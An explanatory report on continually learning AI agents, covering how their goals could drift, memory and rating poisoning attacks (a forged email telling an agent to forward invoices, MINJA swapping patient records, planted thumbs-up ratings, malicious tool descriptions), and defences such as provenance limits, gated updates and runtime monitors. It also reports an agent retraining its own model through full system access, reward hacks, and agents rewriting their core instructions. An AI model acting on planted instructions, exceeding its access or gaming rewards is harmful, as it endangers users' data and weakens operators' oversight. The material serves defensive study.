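Given the agent's instructions, retraining was a reasonable way to solve the problem, and nobody had ruled it out. The tests took place in a controlled environment that made retraining possible. They show that retraining can happen without a hostile agent or user, but not how often it would happen elsewhere. It is therefore risky for operators to assume that an agent's weights are fixed just because no update was planned.

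### Could an agent's goals change?

An agent that starts to refuse less often may still have the same goal of completing the task. Some safety researchers worry that continued learning could change an agent's goals as well as its behaviour. At least three hypotheses describe how this might happen, and the evidence for them varies.

The best-supported hypothesis is that the agent would learn new goals from training on tasks that nobody has curated. Developers can choose training tasks carefully before release and remove those that reward bad behaviour, but after release the agent learns from whatever work its users give it. A sales agent might sell more by pressuring customers, and training could turn this occasional tactic into a general tendency to manipulate people.

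Composer's reward hacks show that live training can reward behaviour that developers don't want, but the hacks were narrow habits that Cursor could correct. The evidence that bad habits spread comes from experiments. Liu and colleagues mixed wrong medical answers into otherwise clean training data and found that models became less honest about unrelated subjects. The effect shrank with the share of wrong answers but appeared even at 1%. Dishonest answers in a test don't show that an agent has a lasting goal it would pursue across different jobs.

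Another hypothesis is that an agent's values could change through reflection. An agent working on a long project has to evaluate whether each smaller goal is worth pursuing, and it might eventually evaluate its main instructions in the same way. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematisation" for the process in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as examples of a simpler, broader principle. For example, a person who cares about particular people might come to care about everyone's welfare equally. The result could be admirable or disastrous, depending on the principle. An agent with a lasting memory could save such a conclusion and act on it later.

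Researchers disagree about whether this is likely. An agent can think about how to do a job without questioning whether to do it, and developers may succeed in training agents not to question their instructions. The closest experimental evidence comes from OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that keeps its core instructions in a file the agent can edit. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The more capable models tended to rewrite their core instructions in response to what they read, while the less capable ones mostly left them unchanged. Agents that began with strict safety instructions made far fewer changes.

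These edits made the agents safer, if anything. Liu and colleagues gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages with hidden instructions designed to mislead an agent. All four fell for fewer of them, with Qwen3-32B going from 53% to 33%. One likely reason is that Moltbook had an unusual amount of discussion about security, which was the subject of 34 of its 100 most popular posts. A forum full of other opinions might have made them less safe. The experiment also shows only that agents will edit their instructions after reading the views of people or other agents, not that they will work out a new set of values.

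The last hypothesis is that goals could spread between instances, the separate running copies of a model. If many instances share a memory or receive the same weight updates, one instance's conclusion could affect all the others. Alex Mallen argues that some goals would spread more easily than others. An instance that wanted to influence future copies would have more reason than others to write its goals into the shared memory. Over time, the memory could contain more goals that involve gaining influence, which Mallen considers mostly dangerous.

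There is some evidence for the first step. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez describes chatbot characters that encouraged users to post text online that would help other people bring out the same character, though people had to do the copying. The OpenClaw test comes closer to direct transmission because one agent's edited file changed the behaviour of three other models, but the researchers copied the file and its effects were beneficial. Neither case shows a harmful goal spreading between agents without human help.

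A harmful goal stored as text would be easier for agents to copy than one stored in weights, but also easier for people to find and delete. Finding and deleting it becomes harder when the text is scattered. Liu and colleagues found that OpenClaw agents saved what they had learned in at least six places, including notes, logs, skill files and program code, so someone who checked only the core instructions could miss most of the changes.

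## Deliberate corruption of what an agent learns

Anyone who can influence what a learning agent experiences can also influence how it behaves later. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. If the agent keeps nothing, the attack ends with the session, but an agent that learns may store the instruction and follow it for months. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory could record the claim as a preference and leak every later invoice too.

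An early case was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users steered it into posting abuse, and Microsoft apologised two days after the launch (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

Businesses now try to influence agents' memories for profit. Microsoft (2026) found 50 prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic, many behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a ready-made request to summarise a page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, and their results varied between assistants and over time, so it isn't clear how many memories the prompts changed.

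### Text that the agent reads

An attacker who acts through the agent's observations needs to control only one thing the agent will read, such as a shared document. Yang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems. The agent worked through sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with each task in a new session. The researchers added a malicious instruction to one tool result in the first session and did not interfere again. They also had a stronger model refine the instruction for each memory system.

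The table gives the percentage of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The last column comes from separate, longer runs that mixed all four kinds of work, after the agent had stored about 50 harmless conversations.

| Memory system | Original instruction | Refined instruction | After a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
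| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

Four of the systems stored at least part of the original instruction in about 98% of runs, so the differences between them arose mostly after storage. Graphiti, for example, often returned extracted facts that didn't include the instruction.

The agent obeyed the refined instruction in 4–26% of the sessions in which it first read it, but in 9–46% of later tasks. A developer who watched only the first session would have underestimated the danger.

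How long the effect lasts depends on the memory system and on what else it contains. In mixed runs of up to 60 sessions without the earlier conversations, the effect faded in four systems but still appeared in about 15% of tasks in Letta, which always keeps a core memory in context. With the earlier conversations in place, the instruction rarely got into that core memory, and Letta was the safest of the five systems.

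A user could find the planted entry by reading the agent's memory, but may have no reason to look while the agent is still completing its tasks. Deleting the entry might not be enough, because an agent that acts on a planted instruction may record what it did, creating new entries with the same instruction. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems.

### Planted ratings

An attacker can change a model's weights through user ratings, which affects everyone who uses the model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker with an ordinary account on a chatbot that its developer trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The attacker can't write the chatbot's answers, but can prompt it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then give a thumbs-up when it chooses the false one.

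Hillel and colleagues simulated the attack on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, using 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them malicious. One false claim described the "wag", an animal they had invented. The model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine test of ability would have missed the attack.

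Honest feedback may not dilute the malicious ratings much. In a test with false financial headlines, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the malicious examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects, so training on them doesn't push the model back towards the truth.

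The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. Even with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers contained the planted claim. Insecure code was easier to plant. With 200 malicious examples, 60% of the model's open-ended coding answers switched off a security check. Ratings may be better at making a model favour something it can already do than at teaching it a new fact. Hillel and colleagues also tried another training method, DPO. They describe its effects as comparable, but report figures of only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers.

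The effect of planted ratings lasts until the developer restores or retrains the model. Before training, the developer might notice an unusual number of ratings about one obscure subject. After training, the developer could detect the change only by testing the model on that subject, and would have to guess which subject to test.

### Ordinary questions to a shared memory

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that requires only an ordinary user account and targets agents whose users all share one memory. Each record in that memory contains a past question and the agent's reasoning, and the agent retrieves the records most similar to a new question as examples to follow.

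In a hospital system, for instance, an attacker asks about patient A and claims that A's data is now under patient B's number. The attacker repeats the question with shorter and shorter versions of the claim, until the agent's memory holds a normal question about A followed by reasoning about B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent may copy that reasoning and return B's records.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on agents for health records, shopping and general questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries planted a malicious record, and 76.8% of victims' later questions led the agent to reason as the attacker intended. The second figure ranged from 57.0% when the attack swapped one patient for another to 98.9% for one version of the shopping agent. In the health and shopping tests, performance on unrelated questions fell by less than 2 percentage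 points on average, so overall accuracy would not have revealed the attack. A doctor might notice that the returned records didn't fit the patient.

Correct records already in memory can offer some protection. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on GPT-4o-mini with one pair of patients. The attack succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory but less than 7% of the time with six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient.

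In Dong and colleagues' tests, the other users' questions never mentioned the attacker's target, which may explain why MINJA did so much better there. If so, new patients would be the most exposed, because the memory would have no correct records to compete with the planted ones.

### Imported tools and self-written skills

An attacker can also publish a tool and wait for someone to install it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes malicious servers for MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools. These servers look legitimate but hide instructions in the tools' descriptions, which can make an agent leak data. The risk lasts until the operator removes the tool. Operators can check whether the tool has changed since they reviewed it and whether data is going to unexpected addresses.

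An agent may write a harmful skill if an attacker has tampered with the task it learns from. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Hermes, an agent that turns completed work into skills. The attacker's step got into a stored skill in 58.3% of cases, and 61.7% of those skills influenced a later session. Hermes also revises its skills after using them. If it treats every step that ran without an error as correct, it may build later improvements around the harmful step.

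Dash and colleagues tried five other kinds of memory attack on both Hermes and OpenClaw, the open-source agent program from the Moltbook experiment. Multiplying how often each kind of attack was stored by how often it later influenced the agent, then averaging the results, gives about 44% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Both agents used the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference probably comes from their design. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when it searches for them, whereas Hermes stores information more readily and loads its memory into every session. These features help an agent learn from experience but can also make it easier to corrupt.

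### Misleading the context recogniser

An attacker can make the recogniser choose the wrong module without altering any of the modules. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that retrieval in a language-model agent typically ranks memories by similarity without checking whether they are trustworthy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an attack, Memmorph, in which three planted records influenced the agent's choice of tool, with a success rate of up to 85.9%. The attacker needs a way to get records into memory, and the effect can last as long as the agent keeps retrieving them.

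Physical access may be enough to corrupt what a robot learns. If the delivery robot uses a camera to recognise floors, glossy film on dry concrete could make it select the gait it uses on oil. A fixed recogniser would recover once the film was gone, but one that had learned from the encounter might keep treating dry concrete as oil.

Testing each module separately would miss this kind of attack, as it would miss a recogniser damaged by training. Operators would have to record which module the agent selects and check its choice in situations where they know the right one.

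### Private and shared memory

One record planted in a memory shared by 1,000 users might affect them all, whereas an attacker would have to reach each user separately if their memories were private. Private memory doesn't protect users from planted ratings, because they still share the model's weights. Dong and colleagues also point out that an attacker can get around isolation by taking over a victim's account.

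Sharing experience between agents lets one user's agent learn from problems that another user's agent has already solved. But in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the benefit depended on the quality of the shared experience, and performance fell when agents' own attempts replaced correct demonstrations. In some failures, an agent applied another user's preferences, even though the system reserved seven of ten preference slots for the current user. Sharing can also expose private information. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a case in which searching a pooled memory returned other users' entries.

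Planted content can also spread between agents that don't share a memory. The same survey describes an attack in which email assistants copied a malicious prompt into messages to their users' contacts, whose assistants then did the same. A compromise is for agents to share general lessons, such as how to use a tool, but keep personal facts and preferences private. This would limit harm to privacy but would not stop someone from planting a bad general lesson.

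### Limiting what an attacker can plant

The simplest defence is to restrict what the agent may store. For example, a rule could let the agent save preferences from the user's own messages but not from documents or web pages. The surrounding program has to enforce this rule, because a language model can't reliably tell where each piece of text in its context window came from. The rule would not stop MINJA, in which the attacker is a legitimate user. Preventing users from writing to one another's memory would stop it, but users would then no longer share what the agent learns.

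Software that scans for malicious text misses many attacks. The best detector in Dash and colleagues' tests, PromptArmor, caught 84.4% of attacks that contained explicit commands but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or experience. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless examples. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't improve its overall detection rate.

Recording an entry's provenance, or where it came from, lets the agent judge it by more than its wording. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) found that a confidently worded false entry could earn a reliability score of 0.96 out of 1. Singh therefore limits an entry's score to the trust given to its source:

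trust = min(source trust, content trust)

If web pages have a source trust of 0.3, for instance, the confident entry gets 0.3 instead of 0.96. In Singh's test, an attacker who flooded the memory with false entries never succeeded against this system but always succeeded against simpler ones. The study is small, and the protection depends on keeping the source labels accurate.

Limiting how much each entry can influence an agent doesn't necessarily limit the influence of a source that submits many entries. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the agent thinks each entry has a 60% chance of being right. If one source submits ten matching entries and the agent treats them as independent, Bayes' rule turns even odds into about 58 to 1. Counting all the entries from one source as a single piece of evidence would prevent this, unless the attacker can pose as several sources. With ratings,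 a developer could use at most five from each account, so an attacker who needed 100 would have to control 20 accounts.

An agent can also lose the provenance of information when it rewrites what it has read. If it summarises a web page in its own notes, the summary may look like its own knowledge. The system therefore has to carry source labels through every summary and copy, which security engineers call taint tracking. Singh describes this requirement but did not implement it.

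Quarantine keeps a new entry out of important decisions until a person or an independent source confirms it. This gives people time to find planted entries but delays useful lessons. A quarantined entry may also look harmless until a particular situation arises or another entry completes it. *MemPoison* (2026) found that defences that check entries as the agent stores them were much less effective against such entries.

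### Deleting the effects of an attack

An operator can delete a planted lesson from a text memory like any other wrong lesson, and source labels make the attacker's other entries easier to find. The agent may have copied the lesson into summaries, skills or other agents' memories, so the operator has to delete those copies too. *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls this an acute open problem for shared memory.

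Weights are harder to correct, partly because each training update depends on the ones before it. Suppose a developer trains on malicious ratings A, then on honest ratings B:

θ₁ = θ₀ − ηg_A(θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − ηg_B(θ₁)

θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient that the ratings produce, and η for the step size. The developer could add ηg_A(θ₀) back to the final weights, but this would not give the model that B alone would have produced, because the second step used a gradient calculated at θ₁, which A had already changed. After thousands of updates, the malicious ratings may have influenced every later step.

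Rolling back to the parameters θ₀ removes the effects of the malicious ratings, and retraining on the honest ratings B restores what the agent learned from them. The developer can do this only if they have kept the honest ratings and a record of which ratings came from the attacker.

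## Testing a change before keeping it and limiting its effects

Rolling back an agent after an attack can erase good lessons along with bad ones, so it is better to test changes and catch the harmful ones before the agent keeps them. These tests can also catch harmful changes that come from ordinary use. Some will still get through, so designers also limit what an agent can do, regardless of what it has learned.

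### From proposal to release

Suppose that a customer-service agent keeps approving refunds for orders that are too old. It proposes a new rule for itself, which is to look up the order date before discussing a refund. A careful developer would take the rule through several stages:

1. In an isolated trial, the agent uses the rule in a copy of the system, where it can't email customers or move money.
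2. The agent replays past cases, including some it got wrong and some it handled well.
3. It works through held-out tests, which are tasks that played no part in producing the rule. Some measure its ability, and others check that it still refuses harmful requests.
4. The developer releases the rule to a small share of customers.
5. For a set period, the developer monitors complaints, refunds and other results for these customers and compares them with everyone else's.
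6. The developer either accepts the rule for all customers or rolls it back.

Replay takes few resources, but a recorded customer can't answer a new question. If the rule makes the agent ask for an order number, the recording may not contain one. A limited release avoids this problem, but it exposes real customers to the rule and takes a long time to reveal rare harm. If nothing goes wrong in n independent conversations, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 conversations without a problem, the rule might still be doing harm in 1% of cases. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without harm. A company with many users can collect that many quickly, but a five-hour update cycle like Cursor's is too short to reveal a security hole that takes months to notice.

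The held-out tests have to measure safety separately from ability. A test that counted only fixed bugs would not have shown that Shao and colleagues' coding agent had become much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Keeping notes only if they help on new tasks

Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, compared several ways for a language-model agent to improve by writing notes for itself. Their own system, RSEA, keeps a general strategy, a list of reusable skills and a set of step-by-step procedures. In each round, the agent works through practice tasks, rewrites all its notes and tries the new version on separate validation tasks. RSEA saves the new notes as its best version only if:

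V(new notes) > V(best notes so far)

Here V is the score on the validation tasks. The first "best version" is an empty page, so the notes have to score higher than no notes. If they never do, the agent goes into use unchanged.

The table compares RSEA with the unchanged agent and with two methods that have no held-out check. One, Dynamic Cheatsheet, rewrites a single page of advice as the agent works. The other, Agent Workflow Memory, collects procedures from successful tasks.

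| Method | Held-out check | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Customer service (τ-bench) | Online shopping (WebShop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged agent | – | 64.6% | 41.7% | 0.429 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | No | 70.7% | 36.7% | 0.136 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | No | 65.4% | 51.7% | 0.460 |
| RSEA | Yes | 69.3% | 40.0% | 0.437 |

Dynamic Cheatsheet had the best score on household tasks, but on shopping it scored about two-thirds lower than the unchanged agent. RSEA rejected every set of notes for shopping, so its score of 0.437 is essentially a second measurement of the unchanged agent, and the difference from the first measurement of 0.429 is probably due to chance.

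The results of Nguyen and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that the held-out check matters more than the kind of notes an agent keeps. Agent Workflow Memory has no such check and still did best on customer service and shopping. They also tested RSEA without the check, letting it choose notes by their scores on the practice tasks. On household tasks, the chosen notes scored 100% in practice but 66.7% on new tasks, which is a clear case of overfitting. However, the notes that passed the held-out check scored only slightly higher, at 67.3%.

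Passing the check doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In the customer-service test, RSEA's best validation score rose from 0.20 to 0.36 over successive rounds, but on the final 60 tasks the agent completed one fewer than it did without notes. When a system tries several versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score tends to be partly luck, especially if there are few validation tasks.

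### Rules on probation

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, apply a similar check while an agent is at work. Their software scores the agent after every turn. If the agent's progress stalls or reverses, the software leaves it a notice, and the agent responds by writing a rule to fix the problem. The rule can affect the agent's behaviour immediately but becomes permanent only if it passes a test. The agent can't edit the test, the stored cases or the record of past decisions.

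When replay is possible, the harness reruns up to three cases in which the agent failed and up to two protected cases, in which it did well on at least one measure. All scores run from 0 to 1. The rule has to meet both of these conditions:

- On at least one failed case, the measure it is meant to improve rises by 0.05 or more.
- On every replayed case, no measure falls by 0.05 or more.

Across 16 runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the harness kept 1,244 of them. It rejected 383 because of replay results. Of those, 211 (55%) had fixed the original problem but made a protected case worse, so testing only the original problem would have let them through.

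Tayebati and colleagues compared each run with the same model doing the same tasks without the harness. The average task score was higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically significant on their own. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Terra's score on tasks in simulated apps rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The study had no run that kept every proposed rule without testing it, so these gains can't be attributed to the testing.

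Two protected cases are very few. If a rule breaks 5% of the tasks the agent used to do well, and the harness picks two of those tasks at random, it will miss the damage about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). It would need 59 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one broken task. The 211 rejections are therefore not an estimate of how many rules had side effects, as Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge.

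Some of the 211 may also be false alarms. A language-model agent's results vary between attempts, even with the same instructions. The protected cases are ones that went well, so a second attempt will tend to go slightly worse whether or not the rule is harmful. For the same reason, the failed cases will tend to go better. If a useless rule has a 30% chance of appearing to help on each failed case, it has a 66% chance of appearing to help on at least one of three. Tayebati and colleagues didn't repeat the replays to see how often the verdict would change.

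Replay wasn't possible on one of the benchmarks, Terminal-Bench, because each test would have required rebuilding the whole computer environment. The harness instead checked whether the original problem became less common over the next three sessions. This forward trial has no protected cases, so it can't detect side effects, and it rejected no rules in the four Terminal-Bench runs.

Rules that pass individually can still do harm together. On the simulated apps, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.017 higher with the harness than without it in the first quarter of the tasks, but 0.016 lower in the last quarter. Over the same period, the average number of active rules rose from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted one another or, as with large skill libraries, made it harder for the agent to find the one it needed. The harness also replays its stored cases with all the active rules, but this check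 detects only drops of at least 0.05 on a single case, and the loss here was smaller and spread over many tasks.

Testing with the harness also raised total spending by 72% and made runs take 1.7 to 7 times as long. The measures covered only task performance, so a rule that made the agent less likely to refuse harmful requests could have passed. Because a provisional rule is in force during its test, it can lead the agent to do something irreversible before the test ends.

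### How repeated testing lets harmful changes through

A test that is reliable enough for a single release may be inadequate for an agent that changes constantly. An agent that proposes a change every five hours will propose 144 in a 30-day month. If all of them are harmful and the test wrongly passes 5% of harmful changes, about seven will get through. If only one in five is harmful, between one and two a month will still get through on average.

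The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of accepting any harmful change in the month below 5% limits each of the 144 tests to an error rate of about 0.035%. A typical statistical test then needs nearly three times as many test cases to detect useful changes as often as before. Otherwise, the developer will reject more useful changes.

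Small losses can also add up if each new version is compared only with its predecessor. Suppose a developer accepts any change that makes the agent no more than 0.5 percentage points worse, perhaps because the new version is cheaper or faster. After 20 such changes, the agent could be 10 points worse than the original, even if every test gave the correct result. Comparing each new version with the original would limit the total loss to 0.5 points.

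Medical statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen in drug trials when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software. The table shows the final version's sensitivity (the share of people with a disease whom it correctly identifies) under four approval policies in two simulations. In one, the proposed versions got slowly worse. In the other, they improved at first, then alternated between getting worse and better.

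| Approval policy | Slowly worsening proposals | Proposals that improve, then alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Never change the software | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the latest version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each new version only with the latest approved one produced bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing it only with the original prevented bio-creep, but in the second simulation this policy let the software lose much of its improvement. A program that had improved by 10 points could lose nine of them and still pass. The last policy avoided both problems by requiring each new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved before it.

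Feng and colleagues accounted for the number of tests with an error budget, which limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any period of 15 time steps. Each test uses part of this budget, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the period. If a company ran one test per step and divided the budget equally, each test could have an error rate of about 1.3%. A variant of the policy gives the company more budget when it shows that a new version is clearly better.

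If the budget never refilled, it would eventually run out and the company could make no more changes. Refilling it allows errors to accumulate, up to an expected two bad approvals over 150 steps. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with the automatic policy handling changes in between.

Caution also delays useful changes. When every proposal was a large improvement, the budgeted policy ended with almost the same sensitivity as the policy that compared each proposal with the latest version, but its average sensitivity over the whole simulation was lower (0.753 versus 0.771).

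The budgeted policy failed in a simulation where conditions kept changing. Each proposed version was worse on average than the current one but better at certain times, so the policy sometimes approved one when it looked good. Average sensitivity was 0.687, compared with 0.712 for software that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) is about finding approval rules that can control errors when the data shift. Most agents that learn in the field face shifting data, since changing conditions are the main reason to let them learn.

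Reusing the same test cases weakens the results further. The developer learns something about the test from each pass or fail, so later versions may improve only on those cases. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, describe a defence that reports only rounded scores, which reveal less, and corrects for the number of changes. They found the usual correction too strict when successive versions are similar. Their alternative accounts for that similarity, and in their tests it approved substantially more useful changes while controlling errors.

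### A minimum standard for new policies

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, apply a fixed standard to reinforcement learning. The user chooses a minimum performance, ρ₋, and an acceptable error rate, δ. The system accepts a new policy π only if:

L(π, D, δ) ≥ ρ₋

D is a set of test data, and L is a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance. The probability that L is higher than the policy's true performance is at most δ. If the evidence is weak, L is low and the system keeps the old policy.

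For example, suppose the delivery robot must succeed on at least 80% of gravel crossings. A new gait succeeds on 85 of 100. With δ at 5%, a standard approximation gives a lower bound of 79.1%, so the robot can't adopt the gait yet. If it succeeded on 170 of 200, the success rate would be the same, but the bound would rise to 80.8% and the gait would pass.

The robot might fall during those trials. Thomas and colleagues avoid running the new policy by estimating its performance from recordings of the old one. They multiply the result of each recorded run by a weight:

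w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

The fraction is the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action aₜ in situation sₜ, divided by the old policy's probability of choosing it. Π multiplies the fractions for all the steps together. If the new policy would choose an action 60% of the time and the old policy 30% of the time, that step doubles the weight. Ten such steps give a weight of 1,024, so a few recordings can dominate the estimate. The method therefore needs a lot of data, particularly when the new policy differs greatly from the old one.

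Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the recorded runs to find one promising policy and keep the rest for testing it. They test only one because testing two on the same data and accepting any that passed could raise the error rate to as much as twice the allowed rate. In a simulation of an underpowered car on a hill, the most cautious version of their method found an acceptable improvement with 900 recorded runs. Less strict versions needed far fewer and still accepted a bad policy less than 0.6% of the time, when 5% was allowed.

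The guarantee covers one round of learning. The original paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds was no more than 2δ, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. With δ at 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it guarantees nothing. To keep the overall risk over those 20 rounds to at most 5%, each round would need a δ of 0.25%. The method also assumes that the world behaves as it did when the agent made the recordings, so recordings from dry gravel provide little evidence about the same gait on wet gravel.

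### Backup controllers that can take over

Testing reduces the number of bad changes an agent keeps, but designers can also add a limit that applies to all changes, good or bad. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use this rescue in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* to introduce runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the main controller and overrides it when necessary.

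The monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so that controller can be a person or a neural network. This means engineers don't have to verify the safety system again each time the controller changes, which makes the approach attractive for an agent that keeps learning. Hobbs and colleagues stress that developers still need some confidence in the main controller.

The best-known design is Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers safely and updating control software while a machine was running. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler backup that engineers have verified, and a monitor that chooses between them. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in a form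 equivalent to this:

u = u_main, if φ(x, u_main) is in S

u = u_backup, otherwise

Here x is the machine's current state, u_main is the action the main controller proposes, and φ predicts the state one time step later. S is the set of safe states.

S includes only states from which the backup can keep the machine safe, so a state can be harmless now but still lie outside S. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no controller could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to act while the backup can still prevent a crash.

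An action filter intervenes more gently by changing the proposed action as little as possible. If the proposed action would drive the robot towards a wall at 2 metres per second, the filter might slow it to 1.4. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes several weaknesses. Near the boundary, the filter may switch on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors. For some machines, it must also solve a difficult optimisation problem at every step and may not find an answer in time. A third approach blends the two controllers' commands, but the commands can cancel each other out, as they can in Doya and colleagues' system of weighted modules.

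In some versions of Simplex, the main controller learns from being overruled. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) retrains it while the backup is in charge, penalises actions from which the backup could not have recovered, and can later return control to it. Without the penalty, the controller could come to rely on the backup, much as Composer made broken tool calls when they carried no penalty. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes a shadow mode in which the learned controller practises while the backup keeps control of the machine. The learned controller proposes actions, and software simulates their effects for one time step. Regaining control is not equivalent to passing an acceptance test, because the retrained controller could still be worse at its job in every respect that the safety boundary doesn't cover.

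### When the boundary is in the wrong place

The backup's guarantee depends on a model of the machine and its surroundings. Suppose that the delivery robot is moving at 3 metres per second and can brake as hard as the floor's friction allows. Its stopping distance is:

d = v² / 2μg

Here v is the robot's speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In Dai and colleagues' failed attempt to identify a slippery floor, the estimated μ was 0.89 and the true value was 0.25. The robot needs about 0.5 metres to stop at the estimated value, but about 1.8 metres at the true one. A monitor that used the wrong estimate would let the robot get so close to a wall that it would hit the wall even if the verified backup braked correctly.

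If designers always assumed the worst floor, the robot would stop well short of obstacles on dry concrete. *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes the same dilemma for cars, whose braking limits should differ between dry, wet and snowy roads. It recommends safeguards that adjust to the context and are kept separate from the part of the system that tries to improve performance. Engineers would write the rules for adjusting the safeguards and decide how much risk is acceptable.

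Jäger and colleagues' system adjusts its boundary in this way. Before deployment, they calculate where each of several backup controllers can recover under different conditions. As the robot moves, the monitor combines the results that apply to current conditions and can switch between backups to recover faster. They tested the system in simulation and on a physical robot following a path, where it kept a learned controller within safe limits. The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

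An adjustable boundary lets the robot do more, but it makes safety depend on recognising the context. If the monitor relies on the same recogniser as the learned controller, a single mistake can lead to both the wrong gait and the wrong boundary. A separate friction sensor would reduce this risk. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests letting the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety still hold, so the system has to check those assumptions as well as the robot's position.

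### Harm that a sensor can't measure

A monitor can measure a robot's distance from a wall, but there is no equivalent measurement for bad advice from a customer-service agent. Even for vehicles, many safety filters focus on immediate dangers such as collisions and leaving the road, not on whether a command will prevent the vehicle from completing its mission (*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). A delivery van could avoid every obstacle but take a detour that leaves it without enough charge to get home.

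Fixed permissions are a cruder limit, but they don't require a model of the harm. An operator could let an agent read orders but not change prices, cap each refund at £50, and require a person's approval before it emails a new address. If the surrounding program enforces these limits, they still apply after the agent learns a bad rule. In Irregular's test, the agent was able to retrain its own model because it had full access to the system.

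An agent can still do harm through a series of permitted actions. With a cap of £50 per refund, 200 unjustified refunds could cost £10,000. A daily limit would reduce the loss, but it would apply equally to a justified refund of £40 and an unjustified one. Permissions also can't prevent bad advice from an agent whose job is to give advice.

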